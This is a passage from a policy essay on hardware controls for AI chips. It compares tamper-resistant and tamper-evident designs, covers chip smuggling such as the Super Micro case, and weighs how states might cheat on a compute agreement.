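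No published test seems to show how well Fleet Intelligence resists an owner who wants to fool it, so "untested" remains a fair description, at least for hostile owners. The tool is also unlikely to reach the chips that matter most, because a smuggler can leave it uninstalled. Jensen Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would necessarily accept it, and that he believed the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after server makers had bought the chips.

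### Devices for states that distrust each other

Aarne and Petrie argue that commercial security would often be too weak for an international agreement. Chipmakers compromise on security testing because they rush to release products before their competitors, and buyers cannot easily judge how secure those products are. A state that obeyed a limit on AI training could fall behind a rival that secretly broke it, so it would have good reason to demand devices that the rival cannot defeat.

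Each bloc has reason to distrust devices designed by its rival. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, and say that such a weakness would be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure. They suggest giving each device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. The processors could sit inside nested enclosures made by different blocs. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong.

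Nobody has shown how to build a device that a state cannot defeat, and the flexHEG team acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari points out that hardware controls depend on a handful of companies making the most advanced chips, and this may change before the controls are ready.

Besides the device, Aarne and Petrie want international staff in the factories, a register of chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies looking for violations. In discussing these defences, they assume that if states can detect an attack, they can deter it by threatening to retaliate. Their position is therefore closer to Ansari's than their ambitious hardware suggests.

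### Evidence of tampering instead of resistance

Ansari argues that chips do not have to keep a state out if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear safeguards. The strongest argument for this position is that engineers could deliver such chips sooner than ones that keep a state out. The approach also suits large training runs, because a state would have to alter many chips and leave evidence on each.

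Evidence of tampering is useful only if inspectors see it in time and can trust it. A large training run can finish within a month, so an inspector who found a broken seal three months later would be too late to stop it. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that surveillance footage shows the contractor and another person removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers to fool inspectors (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Asking each chip to sign a random number with its own key would expose a dummy server, so inspectors still need hardware that protects at least that key.

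### What secrecy costs a state

A state that wants to appear compliant cannot freely use its laboratories to tamper with chips. It has to reseal every enclosure it opens without leaving a mark, replace any chip it ruins, and rely on its engineers to keep the work secret. It also has to limit how many chips it alters, because random inspections are likely to catch widespread tampering.

If a state shares an unlocking method with private firms, any of them could leak it, and the chipmaker would then know what to fix. The state might do better to reserve the method for one trusted project, but then most of its firms would gain nothing.

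A state that breaks the rules openly can expel the inspectors, cut the enclosures apart and ruin as many chips as it can spare. Tamper evidence is then irrelevant, and tamper resistance matters because it delays the state. If each chip took six and a half hours to unlock, 100 ion beam machines running day and night could unlock 10,000 chips in 27 days. If each chip needed 5,000 edits of ten minutes, the same work would take more than nine years. Licences would expire long before then, and other states could stop supplying chips or, as Hendrycks and colleagues envisage, sabotage the data centres.

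A state that openly breaks an agreement can mount the strongest laboratory attacks on the hardware, but it is the easiest violator to identify. A state that cheats in secret cannot attack the hardware as strongly, but it may be more dangerous to the agreement because the other members keep obeying the rules.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Unlike Aarne and Petrie, Hendrycks and colleagues could accept a chip that a superpower can unlock, mostly because the two groups have different adversaries in mind. Ansari sets a different standard for each kind of attacker. Nvidia's warning about kill switches concerns attacks on honest owners, so it could be right even if the switch worked perfectly against dishonest ones.

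They do disagree about some facts. Ansari cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that most assessments find chip diversion relatively small and insignificant. That view is hard to reconcile with CNAS's median estimate, and the $2.5 billion Super Micro case makes it even less plausible. If smuggling is as large as CNAS estimates, hardware that inspectors have to visit cannot be enough.

Ansari doubts that a state could afford to attack thousands of chips one at a time, but there is less evidence on this question because nobody has tested such attacks on a working AI chip with a governance function. Nobody has measured how much a licence check would add to the risks that honest owners already face, either.

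Independent attacks on real devices could partly answer both questions. Aarne and Petrie propose a programme that gives security researchers randomly selected devices to break. Any successful attack would set an upper limit on the cost of breaking the device, although a state laboratory might know a cheaper method.
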